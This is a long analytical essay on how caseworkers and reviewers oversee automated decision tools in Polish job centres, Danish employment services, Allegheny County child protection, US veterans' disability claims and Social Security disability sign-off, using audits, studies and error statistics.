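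Suppose a woman registers because she needs health insurance. She gets 1 point for being a woman, 4 for her reason, and another 4 if she admits she would not have registered if she had other insurance. If she also says she has no chance of finding work and the office should find her a job, she gets 7 more. That gives her 16 of the 23 points that would put her in Profile II, before the counsellor has asked what work she can do.

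Profile III did the most damage. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that it may have restricted access to help for 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Its one advantage was that people kept their health insurance without having to look for work. There was no dedicated procedure for appealing against a profile, so the counsellor's check was the main protection against a wrong one.

### What the Polish override rate measured

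Counsellors could accept the proposed profile or change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites a ministry figure from 2015 showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Later counts were higher but still below 4%. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had changed a profile at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so at a rate of 0.58% she would have changed one or two of their profiles.

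The software made it easier to accept a profile than to change it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, while accepting it required no explanation. A message on the screen also reminded her that the system registered every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. Counsellors also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

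Counsellors also had little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. Counsellors probably skipped some of the questions.

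The low override rate is a concern because Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the profiling tool failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and they had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. One assumption was that 20% of people should be in Profile I, 60% in Profile II and 20% in Profile III. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%.

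This makes it hard to say what a correct profile would have been. A counsellor might know that someone needed training, but she had nothing to check that person's "employability" against, because the boundaries between the profiles partly reflected how the ministry wanted to distribute money. Even a conscientious reviewer with an hour per case would have had this problem.

The 0.58% also leaves out counsellors' influence before the software calculated a score. They chose the listed answer closest to what a person had said, but the list didn't always fit. For instance, homelessness was not among the 22 possible reasons for difficulty in finding work. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, or poor job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever the automated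 score.

A counsellor who knows roughly how the scoring works can get the profile she wants without overriding the computer. HIIG describes some offices where the computer's profile effectively settled the decision, others where it was one part of a broader diagnosis, and others where staff adjusted it to what the client wanted. All three practices count as agreement with the computer in the recorded rate.

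I would not count most of this as review, though. In its manual, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match his answers, which directs their attention more to cheating than to mistakes by the tool. The unemployed person could not see the list of answers or which ones the counsellor had ticked. If she misunderstood him, he could not correct her, and the score would contain her mistake from the start.

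### Why Poland ended the scheme

The job centres left almost all the profiles unchanged, despite their low opinion of profiling. In a government evaluation, 44% said it was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch.

Most of the pressure to end profiling came from other institutions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in Profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the constitutional court, which ruled unanimously in 2018, on procedural grounds, that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to the minister. The government then abolished profiling, effective no later than December 2019.

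These checks took time, and about five years passed between the first profiles and their abolition. If the annual estimate is right, Profile III may have restricted help for well over a million people in that period, counting each person once for every year they spent in it.

The Polish results describe a past practice. On 1 June 2025, a new labour market act also replaced the statute under which job centres had assigned profiles, according to council minutes from Kolbuszowa (2025).

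### ASTA and the 50 variables

Danish job centres had ASTA, a machine learning model that estimated whether a newly unemployed person was at risk of long-term unemployment. It compared 50 variables with data on earlier cases and rated the person green for low risk, yellow for medium or red for high. The colour was meant to influence how much of its resources the job centre spent on that person.

The evidence on how caseworkers used ASTA is limited but detailed. *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige* (Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev, 2023) analyses a field study by Flügge and colleagues (2022) of the job centre in Lyngby-Taarbæk, a municipality north of Copenhagen. Flügge and colleagues held 16 interviews with four caseworkers and observed them for ten hours. ASTA was still being piloted, so the caseworkers may have been more sceptical of it, or less used to it, than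 they would have been after a few years.

Caseworkers could accept the score or depart from it by writing a note in the file. Checking it properly meant looking at the variables, which they rarely did, even when they disagreed with the colour. One said there was no time to go through 50 variables. Nobody had taught them how to assess the weights, and they did not know the model's margin of error.

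Some of the variables also struck them as irrelevant or misleading. ASTA used whether the person had agreed to receive text messages from the job centre, and whether they had updated their online CV. But it checked the CV before anyone had told the person to update it. A caseworker who knows the procedure will spot this immediately, but she can't tell whether the CV affected a particular person's colour, because ASTA apparently did not show how it had weighted the variables in that case.

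The caseworkers' main complaint was that ASTA put too many people in the yellow group. One estimated that of 300 newly unemployed people, about 250 were rated yellow and only 20 to 25 green or red. (These numbers are a rough recollection and don't add up to 300.) The caseworker considered the system useless because a yellow rating did not help in deciding whom to prioritise.

That is a reasonable complaint about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the colours were wrong, because most newly unemployed people may be at medium risk. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers took the mix of cases they were used to as the correct one. To find out which predictions were more accurate, the job centre would have had to record both the caseworkers' and ASTA's, then wait to see who stayed unemployed.

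### Explaining a score in a reasoned decision

Danish law requires an authority to give reasons for a decision that does not fully grant what a citizen asked for. The reasons must include the considerations that mattered, and if the caseworker used her judgment, she must explain that too. Writing only that the decision rests on an overall assessment is never enough.

This duty did not apply to ASTA's score. Legally, the score did not settle anyone's rights, so it was a procedural step, like a decision to ask the parties for comments. A job centre could therefore let a colour influence how much help someone got without explaining the colour to them. I think this is a weakness in the law, at least if the colour greatly affects how much help people get.

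Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues consider what would have happened if a job centre had used the score in an actual decision. The caseworker would have had to explain how facts such as age, health and education led to the result, but she could not have done so because she did not know the weights. Even if she had known them, she would have struggled to keep 50 interacting variables in mind, because people can hold only about four items in short-term memory. An appeal body would have had the same difficulty.

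A caseworker who judges a case herself can at least point to the facts that persuaded her, and a colleague can check those facts against the file. If she simply adopts a yellow score, she has nothing comparable to point to. This difference remains even if human caseworkers can't fully explain their judgments either. Olsen and colleagues (2019), whom Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues cite, argue that the duty to give reasons should not be stricter for an algorithm than for a person. This seems right as far as it goes, and Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues agree that an authority need not list every variable.

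Simplifying the output might help. ASTA could have listed the three or four facts that most affected a person's score, and the caseworker could have checked whether they were true and relevant. This would not have proved the score right, since the other variables also affect it, but it would have made mistakes like the one about the CV easier to catch.

By 2023 the authorities had dropped ASTA because they lacked a legal basis for using it, not because its caseworkers had doubts. The decision followed a 2022 opinion from the Danish data protection authority. ASTA had been a commercial product, and Copenhagen's employment agency was already using it when AlgorithmWatch's *Denmark* covered it. Denmark also had a separate national profiling tool, so profiling there did not end with ASTA.

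### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe also developed a scoring model for child protection. The model gave a family 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Gladsaxe stopped work on it in 2019 after the data protection authority refused permission. The best-studied case of how staff review such scores in practice is in the United States.

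Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of more serious abuse allegations. A call screener writes down what the caller says, looks up the county's records on the family, and then runs the tool. It uses administrative records on matters such as earlier child welfare cases, jail and mental health treatment, and shows a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years.

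The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Both see the score, but the caseworker who later visits the family does not. This is a sensible precaution, because a high score could influence what she notices in the home. It also makes the investigation a fairly independent check on the score, at least for the families the county decides to visit.

For most scores, staff can decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can decide against it, with a recorded reason. In the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018, this applies to scores of 18 or more if there are younger children in the household. A screener who disagrees with a high score therefore has to persuade her supervisor, whereas a Polish counsellor only had to type a justification.

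### A period of wrong scores

A fault discovered after the launch had caused the software to miscalculate some of the tool's inputs, so staff had seen scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones. Such tests are rare because no authority would deliberately show staff wrong scores for real children.

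The researchers calculated what the score should have been for each report and compared it with the score that staff had seen. Suppose two groups of families had a displayed score of 15, but the correct score was 9 for the first group and 19 for the second. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often, while staff who also used other information should investigate the second group more often.

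De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child protection staff were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

I find this the most encouraging result on caseworker review, but staff could have produced it without noticing the fault. A screener who reads an alarming report about a family with a long record will want to investigate, whether or not she suspects that the score is too low. The finding is also a difference in rates, so staff still followed some of the wrong scores. And the "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so it may still be a poor prediction for a particular child.

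The fault affected the first version of the tool, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of the current scores. Its finding on human behaviour is more likely to still apply, provided that staff have the same access to other information as before.

### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Giving staff discretion might also let their prejudices affect decisions. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of hotline decisions in Allegheny County with those the algorithm would have produced alone. They also interviewed the people who made the actual decisions.

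Using the algorithm's scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. An important limitation is that the tool uses administrative records and not the content of the allegation, so a family with a long history of using public services can get a high score even if the new report is trivial.

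The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because it had never let the algorithm decide alone. This is true and limits what we can conclude from the 20% figure about the county's practice, but the comparison is still useful for anyone considering whether to remove human review.

Workers could narrow the gap without making better decisions, by investigating fewer Black children who are in danger or more white children who aren't. Cheng and colleagues also looked at accuracy and found more mixed results. Accuracy is hard to measure here because the county mostly learns what happens in the families it investigates, and because removal from the home is itself the county's decision. If the county is too quick to remove children from some groups, a model that predicts removals will look accurate for those groups.

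### The Grimon and Mills trial

None of these studies shows whether children are safer when staff see a score. Grimon and Mills (2022) tested this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams of social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. The trial randomised whether they could see the algorithm's score for that report.

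Hospital admissions for injuries were around 30% lower among the children whose teams could see the score. Racial disparities in contact with child protection also narrowed. Hospital admissions are a better measure than most in this field because they don't depend directly on the agency's own decisions. But serious injuries are rare, so I would treat the exact percentage with caution until another county gets a similar result.

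Grimon and Mills's analysis of notes from the discussions suggests that the benefit came from teams concentrating on the details of the allegation because the score covered the family's history, rather than from teams simply following the score. If so, an agency would lose part of the benefit by replacing the teams with the algorithm or by pressing staff to agree with the score.

The trial compared staff who had a score with staff who had none. It included no planted errors, so it could not measure how many wrong scores the teams caught. A team discussing a case is also a stronger form of review than one caseworker alone, so the result may not apply to a single official with a queue of files.

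The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny County's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county was still using the tool at that time.

### Why staff behaved so differently

*How Context Matters* (2025) studied the Polish case and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the algorithm. Comparing Poland with Denmark and Pennsylvania allows a rough test of four more specific explanations.

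| | Poland | ASTA | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the score | A few minutes' conversation, mostly the same answers that produced the score | The caseworker's own knowledge of the person | The allegation and the family's records |
| Time | About 5 minutes per interview | Too little to examine 50 variables | Enough to look up records before running the tool |
| Knowledge of the tool | A manual, but a hidden formula | No guidance on the weights | Limited |
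| Cost of disagreeing | A justification and a logged change | A note in the file | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| What staff did | Accepted over 99% of profiles in the early figures | Rarely examined the score, and some ignored it | Departed more often from wrong scores |

People most often explain Polish counsellors' reluctance to change profiles by the personal risk of disagreeing, which surely contributed but can't be the whole explanation. Allegheny County also deterred staff from overriding high scores, by requiring a supervisor's approval, yet they still overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. The kind of deterrent may matter more than its strength. A supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it, whereas a Polish counsellor who changed a profile was solely responsible, and the change was logged where the ministry might read it. The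 legal right to override that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems would have made little difference to Polish counsellors, who already had one.

Lack of time explains the Polish case well but ASTA less well, because the Danish caseworkers were also short of time and still disagreed with the tool. I think time mostly affects the quality of disagreement. A caseworker can think a colour is wrong in a second, but needs perhaps half an hour to find out why. If an office doesn't give its staff that time, they will accept or reject the tool's assessments blindly, depending on how much they trust the tool.

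Training in the tool explains even less, because staff in all three places knew little about how it produced the scores. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) found that workers in Pennsylvania relied on their knowledge of the case and their own beliefs about what the tool could do. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how they used it. Better training would probably have helped the Danish caseworkers most, since they made their own assessments but could not compare them with the model's.

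Independent information is the last of the four explanations, and I consider it the best. The hotline screeners could compare the score with the allegation they heard, which the tool did not use, and with the records it had misread. The Polish counsellor mostly had the answers she had just typed in, so checking the profile meant little more than checking the computer's arithmetic. If she had misunderstood the person, the profile would repeat her mistake and appear to confirm it.

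Three cases can't settle this, because they differ in country, task, tool and measure. In Poland, an override is a logged change to one of three profiles, while most Allegheny scores come with no recommendation, so there is often nothing to override. The higher stakes in child protection may also make people more careful. Experiments can vary one of these conditions at a time, but they usually don't involve real cases.

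If independent information is what matters, the reviewer must be able to interpret it. Hotline screeners judge allegations about families every day, so they know what a worrying one sounds like. Anna's caseworker had the October report to compare with the AI assessment but lacked the medical training to interpret the report.

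## Senior review and inspection of US veterans' disability claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its claims staff an automated summary of a veteran's medical records and access to the records themselves, so they have the independent information that Polish counsellors lacked. But the summary is meant to save them time reading the records, so someone who relies on it may never see what it leaves out. Quality reviewers, senior colleagues and inspectors can catch the resulting mistakes, but normally only after VA has decided the claim.

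### What Automated Decision Support does

VA pays monthly compensation for illnesses and injuries connected with military service, and rates each disability from 0% to 100%. Traditionally, one employee gathers the evidence and another, the rater, decides the claim. In December 2021, VA began to automate evidence gathering, starting with veterans in Boise, Idaho, who wanted a higher rating for high blood pressure.

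The tool, now called Automated Decision Support, collects the veteran's VA and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary, according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination before a rater sees the file. The first version was a search engine with fixed rules. GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA's inventory now describes the tool as machine learning. By April 2026 VA was using it for about 50,000 decisions a month, and the agency plans to extend it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027. The tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM, according to The War Horse.

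The rater still has to judge how severe the condition is, how far it stems from military service and what disability percentage to assign. For high blood pressure, she must decide which readings are typical of the veteran and which are not, for example because they come from a visit to the emergency room. Every summary in the first version included a warning that it did not cover all medical sources and that the rater had to check the others herself.

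VA officials told Congress in April 2026 that the tool makes no decisions and that raters can look for anything missing. However, a rater must first suspect that something is missing. One official said the screens show employees that "this piece has been satisfied", which gives them little reason to look.

### The third blood pressure reading

VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is the department's internal watchdog and is independent of the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which handles claims. For its 2023 report, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, inspectors examined 60 of the first 183 blood pressure claims that VBA had processed with the tool. They found duplicate, wrong or missing evidence in 28 of the 60 summaries.

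Some mistakes were easy to spot. One summary contained a reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure.

In a harder case, a veteran had three readings on the same day, and only one was high enough for a higher rating. The summary listed that one and one of the others. The rater apparently looked only at these two, treated the high reading as typical, and raised the rating. If she had seen all three, she would have known that two were too low for the increase. Anna's caseworker had the October report in the file she opened, but this rater would have had to search the treatment records for a reading she didn't know existed. Raters told the inspectors that, despite the warning, there was a risk they would use only the summary.

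The inspectors also found that 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong, but mostly for another reason. In December 2021 a project leader had told staff by email that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, although VA's manual requires three readings at an examination. Raters said they would decide a claim differently if it was in the project.

When VBA asked VA's lawyers about this, they saw little risk because the rater has to review all the evidence meticulously anyway. Their answer relied on manual review to safeguard a tool that was supposed to reduce it. The lawyers had not consulted a doctor. VBA's Compensation Service, which develops policy for disability claims, learned of their answer and obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough. National quality staff re-examined 35 claims that raters had decided based on a single reading, and 27 needed correction.

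A rater who followed the email could not have found this problem by checking her case more carefully, because her decision was correct under the instructions in it. The inspectors found the problem by comparing those instructions with the manual. Settling the question also required medical knowledge. Raters do not need to be doctors, whereas a physician signs off many Social Security disability claims.

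### Quality reviews with perfect scores

VBA has a national program and local teams that check random samples of decisions every month. They had checked only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. Even if 27% of the decisions were wrong, as in the inspectors' sample, a random sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time. The sampling was designed to measure accuracy across VBA and was almost useless for judging a small new project.

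A second check covered far more cases but did worse. Local quality staff reviewed 167 of the 183 claims specifically to see whether the automation had worked, and reported that every summary was accurate. The summaries they approved included most of those in which the inspectors had found faults. A contractor later reviewed 37 summaries and found errors in all of them.

Project leaders could not explain the 100% score. One suggested that the local staff lacked expertise in automation. That is probably only part of the explanation, because comparing a summary with the underlying records takes more patience than knowledge of software. The leaders had known of problems with the summaries since January 2022, so the score should have made them suspicious.

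These results come from an early version of the tool. VA OIG closed all four of its recommendations, including the one on the accuracy of the summaries, between November 2024 and December 2025. This means it accepted that VBA had acted on them.

### Asking a senior adjudicator to look again

A veteran who disagrees with a decision can request a higher-level review within a year of the decision notice, under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. The reviewer is a more senior adjudicator who considers the claim afresh, according to *VA Higher-Level Review*, a commercial guide for claimants. The reviewer differs from the rater in seniority, not medical qualification.

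| Role | Who does it | What they can examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | A trained VA employee | The summary, the claims folder and other medical record systems | Makes the decision |
| Quality reviewer | VBA's national or local quality staff | Claims from random samples | After the decision |
| Higher-level reviewer | A more senior adjudicator | Only the record that the first adjudicator had | After the decision, at the veteran's request |
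| Inspector General | Inspectors independent of VBA | Files, rules, internal documents and interviews | After the decision, for a chosen sample |

The veteran cannot submit new evidence for a senior review. If the rater overlooked a reading in the file, the senior reviewer can still find it. If VA never collected a relevant record, or never ordered an examination that the law required, the reviewer usually has to send the claim back so that VA can correct the failure. The veteran then waits for another decision.

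Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, filed his claim in November 2024, and VA denied him compensation for most of his conditions. His lawyer requested a higher-level review, and VA admitted mistakes in collecting his medical evidence. In January 2026 he posted VA's notices about these mistakes online, and he eventually received compensation for some of the conditions. It isn't clear whether the tool had prepared his file, but the review evidently found mistakes that the first rater had missed.

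VA also intended these reviews to improve later decisions. In the rule that established them, published on GovInfo, it argued that a reviewer who sees only the original record can give useful feedback for training. This is sensible, since new evidence would make it hard to tell whether the first rater made a mistake. But VA gets no such feedback when a rating is too high, because the veteran has no reason to contest it; the veteran with the missing third reading, for example, would probably never have asked for a review.

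### What 329,000 errors and 94% accuracy measure

*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) is an investigation published in November for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The full account on KSL reports that VA's count of errors in gathering evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal 2021, just before it introduced the tool, to over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from 23% to 35%.

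VA's press secretary replied that there was no evidence the tool caused errors. He said the number of denials going to higher-level review had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, so reviewers naturally found more errors.

He has a point about the total. At the old error rate, four times as many appeals would have raised the number of errors from 66,000 to about 264,000. By this rough calculation, volume explains three quarters of the increase, though the true share may be lower because his comparison starts a year earlier than the error count. But volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of cases, and he did not address this when The Beam asked him about it. The share might have risen because decisions got worse, reviewers became stricter or veterans with stronger cases started to appeal.

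VA prefers another figure, its accuracy over 12 months. This was 94.02%, according to MeriTalk, the best result in two years but below VA's target of 96%. Quality staff calculate it by scoring each condition separately in a sample of approved and denied claims. A congressman noted at the April hearing that accuracy falls to 83.31% if a claim counts as correct only when every condition in it is correct.

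The two percentages can easily describe the same mistakes. If a claim has three conditions and VA gets each one right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole claim right 83% of the time (0.94³). VA says it switched to counting conditions because this gives more detail on what goes wrong. It does, but a veteran with several conditions will care more about the lower figure.

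An accuracy of 94% is also compatible with hundreds of thousands of errors. VA processed a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. If 16.7% of them contained at least one error, about 500,000 claims would have errors. The accuracy rate comes from a sample of claims in general, whereas the 329,000 errors come only from appealed claims, and many veterans never appeal.

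Neither number shows whether the tool causes errors, because VA's published statistics don't separate the tool's errors from those of its staff. Raters in Boise began using the tool in December 2021 and eight offices had it a year later, so VA could have tested this during the rollout by comparing error rates for the same condition in offices with and without it. The tool might prevent some errors, because it orders an examination when the evidence is insufficient.

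Still, the press secretary's claim that there is no evidence goes too far. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VA had refused his asthma claim without examining him for it. That year, staff at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. The tool has contributed to some errors, but nobody outside VA can say whether it accounts for 1% or 50% of the increase.

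### Staff cuts, new laws and lost mail

The error count rose every year after 2021, so staff cuts, a popular explanation, cannot explain the first part of the increase. In July 2026 a Democratic congresswoman said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Fewer examiners with more claims would have less time to look beyond a summary.

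The PACT Act of 2022 fits the timing better. It extended benefits to many veterans exposed to toxic substances, which brought in more claims and made some of them harder to decide. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, also describes weak oversight of examinations by private contractors and gaps in the training of claims staff. Both could lead to errors whether or not VA used the tool.

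VA OIG (2026) found that, because of problems with unidentified mail, VBA could not ensure that staff considered all the evidence on record. A check of more mail in June and July 2026 showed no significant improvement. A summary tool cannot include evidence, such as a doctor's letter, that VA hasn't matched to the right veteran.

Staff also make many mistakes. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports an inspection that found at least one error in about 38% of decisions on painful scars. VA objected that most of these errors were procedural and that only seven of the 130 decisions examined had led to a wrong payment. This objection is fair, and it helps explain how an inspection can find so many errors while VA reports 94% accuracy. But VA also claimed that the seven were only 0.015% of all decisions. It divided them by all 47,300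 decisions, which assumes that none of the unexamined decisions had led to a wrong payment. The inspectors projected 920 overpayments, or about 2% of all decisions.

Staff can also introduce errors when they overrule a machine. VA's rating software applies fixed rules, and staff can override its warnings and results. VA OIG estimated that about 9,900 overrides between April and September 2024 were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification, though many others were proper. VBA did not regularly review the quality of overrides or give clear guidance on what justified one. FedScoop reported that some managers and quality staff did not know they had tools for monitoring overrides. Without that feedback, raters have no way to learn that their overrides are wrong.

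### Automatic payments to survivors

The Inspector General's most widely reported findings of 2026 concern another system, which VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service uses to grant monthly compensation to survivors of veterans who died of a service-connected condition. The system extracts data from the application and the death certificate and applies fixed rules to them. If a claim meets all the rules, the system grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes the letter without human involvement. Staff decide the claims it cannot grant, so it never refuses anyone by itself.

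For VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), inspectors examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 automatic grants from September 2023 to August 2024. Half of the sample involved high blood pressure as a cause of death, because early tests had suggested that these claims were riskier. The inspectors weighted the results to allow for this. They found that:

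- all 160 decisions failed to list the evidence properly
- 145 letters left out findings in the survivor's favour, which VA must normally respect in later decisions
- 134 internal summary sheets had information in the wrong order
- 9 claims led to a wrong payment

From this sample, the inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. WHQR's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), overstates this, because the evidence supported most of the grants. Survivors mostly received the right benefit but a deficient explanation.

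The wrong payments are more serious. The system had granted some benefits without medical evidence linking the death to a service-connected condition, and others without verifying that the claimant was eligible. The inspectors' cautious lower limits for these payments were $2.7 million and 2% of the grants. Their central estimates were $6.7 million and 418 grants, or about 5%, but these were based on only nine cases, so the true numbers could be quite different.

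No caseworker had checked the work containing these errors. The only human check was a quality review of the system's output, in which reviewers used a checklist to assess whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right decision. The checklist did not cover whether the letters met all the legal requirements. VBA's checklist for claims decided by staff was more thorough.

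VBA defended the difference by arguing that the longer checklist is meant to find human variation, which a system with fixed rules does not have. Fixed rules do produce consistent letters, so VBA wouldn't need to read thousands of them. But it would need to check a few thoroughly, because a defect in the rules will recur in every letter they affect. A VBA analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The service decided that the letters met the legal requirement and closed the report that month. The inspectors found similar errors when they checked 20 decisions from autumn 2025.

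The inspectors recommended that VBA bring the automated decisions and letters into line with the law and its own procedures, revise the checklist, and ask VA's lawyers whether its modernisation plan complied with the PACT Act. Under the act, automation "should not be end-to-end", and Congress had not been told in the plan that some of these grants involved no human. The lawyers had advised in 2022 that the "end-to-end" wording was not binding.

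VBA agreed to revise the checklist and, in principle, to consult the lawyers. It agreed only partly with the first recommendation and insisted that its automated decisions met all legal requirements, although its own quality staff had agreed with the inspectors about the errors. But it promised better letters on a new platform by 31 October 2026. VA OIG closed the recommendations on the checklist and the legal advice on 8 July 2026. The recommendation on the decisions and letters was still open in late August.

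## Medical sign-off on US Social Security disability claims

VA's raters decide disability claims without a doctor's approval. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits to the general population, normally requires a doctor or psychologist to sign the first decision on a claim. Between 1999 and 2018 it made two exceptions. Nineteen states and Guam let staff decide many claims without that signature, and from 2010 staff in every state could approve the strongest claims on their own, including those a predictive model had picked out. Comparing decisions with and without the signature gives some idea of what a specialist adds and costs. Neither exception involved anything like today's language models, so this is evidence about staffing and triage.

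### The examiner and the consultant

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two disability programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) covers people who have worked and paid into the system, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) covers people in financial need. Both require a condition that prevents substantial work and will probably last more than a year or end in death.

A local SSA office checks the non-medical requirements and sends the claim to a state agency that the federal government funds. A disability examiner there collects the medical records, orders another examination if necessary, and applies SSA's rules. A medical or psychological consultant then reviews the medical part of the case, which can include the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the work the person can still do. The examiner and the consultant are jointly responsible for the decision,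 according to a 2010 rule on GovInfo. In Anna's case, the consultant would be the first person with medical training to compare the March and October reports.

The examiner doesn't need a medical licence, but the consultant must have a professional qualification, which need not be a medical degree. In 2013 the role was open to physicians, psychologists, optometrists, podiatrists and speech-language pathologists. Some consultants are employees of the state agency and others are contractors. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that some state agencies did not carry out the eligibility checks or training that SSA's policy requires.

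A consultant also has to be free to disagree. An association of consultants alleged that state agencies had altered or destroyed assessments and pressured consultants to reach particular conclusions. It also alleged that examiners looked for consultants who would give them the assessment they wanted. Congressional staff asked for an investigation, which led to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Services Medical Consultant Assessments* (2010). The allegations don't show that any of this was common, but examiners who can choose their reviewers could weaken the check without altering any documents.

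### A model that picks out strong claims

SSA introduced Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) in the Boston region in 2006 and extended the process to all states in 2007. A predictive model analyses specific data in each electronic claim file to identify claims in which the person is very likely to be disabled and staff can quickly and easily verify what the person says (Social Security Administration, 2007). Anna's claim would probably fail the second condition because her two specialist reports conflict.

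A related scheme, compassionate allowances, uses a list of diseases so severe that they always qualify. SSA started with 50 conditions in 2008 and added 38 in 2010. Selection is simpler than in QDD because it depends only on whether the claimant reports a listed condition.

In both schemes, the computer only moves a claim into a faster queue. An examiner must still obtain the evidence and apply the same criteria as for any other claim. At first, a consultant also had to approve the decision. In 2007, SSA rejected a proposal to drop this step, but it changed its mind in 2010, citing its experience with QDD and the good accuracy of states that were already testing decisions without consultants.

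From 12 November 2010, examiners could approve QDD claims and compassionate allowances on their own if the decision was fully favourable. They still needed a consultant to refuse a claim, to find that a disability had started later than the claimant said, or to find that an unlisted condition was as severe as one in SSA's list of impairments. The authority did not cover children's SSI claims. SSA extended it several times, and *Extension of the Expiration Date for State Disability Examiner Authority* (SSA, 2016) set 28 December 2018 as its final end date.

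These limits made the model's mistakes fairly harmless to claimants. If it missed a strong claim, the claim went through the ordinary process and took longer. If it selected a weak one, the examiner still needed a consultant to refuse it. The main danger was that an examiner would approve a claim that a doctor would have questioned. Federal staff partly guarded against this, since the law requires them to review at least half of all state approvals. This is selective review by another authority, because the approvals to be reviewed are selected by a predictive model.

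Of the five people and organisations that commented on the 2010 rule, only a former state consultant opposed it. He expected quality to fall once the close supervision of a pilot ended. SSA replied that his experience was almost 20 years old and that its recent results showed no such problem. He also said that letting examiners approve claims but not refuse them implied that people deserve a doctor's opinion before a refusal. SSA denied that this was its reason. It would have been a good reason, because a doctor's review can prevent a claimant from wrongly losing an income but only delays a correct approval.

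The gains were small. According to the Social Security Advisory Board's *The Single Decision Maker Pilot* (2015), a study by SSA's quality office found that the new authority saved about three days on claims that took 13 days on average. It also led to around 250 additional approvals. A simple comparison showed no significant difference in accuracy, but the sample was too small for the fuller analysis the office ran on other claims.

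### Deciding ordinary claims without a consultant

The single-decisionmaker test was much broader and used no predictive model. It was one of 83 changes that SSA proposed in 1994 to cope with a growing number of claims. Examiners in the test could approve or refuse most claims alone and decide when a complex case needed a consultant. SSA hoped this would speed up simple cases and leave consultants more time for hard ones.

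Consultants still had to sign SSI decisions on children and any decision that was less than fully favourable and involved a mental impairment. Because Anna has depression, an examiner in a test state couldn't have refused her claim without a consultant's signature. If she had only had arthritis, the examiner could have refused it without asking a doctor about the October flare.

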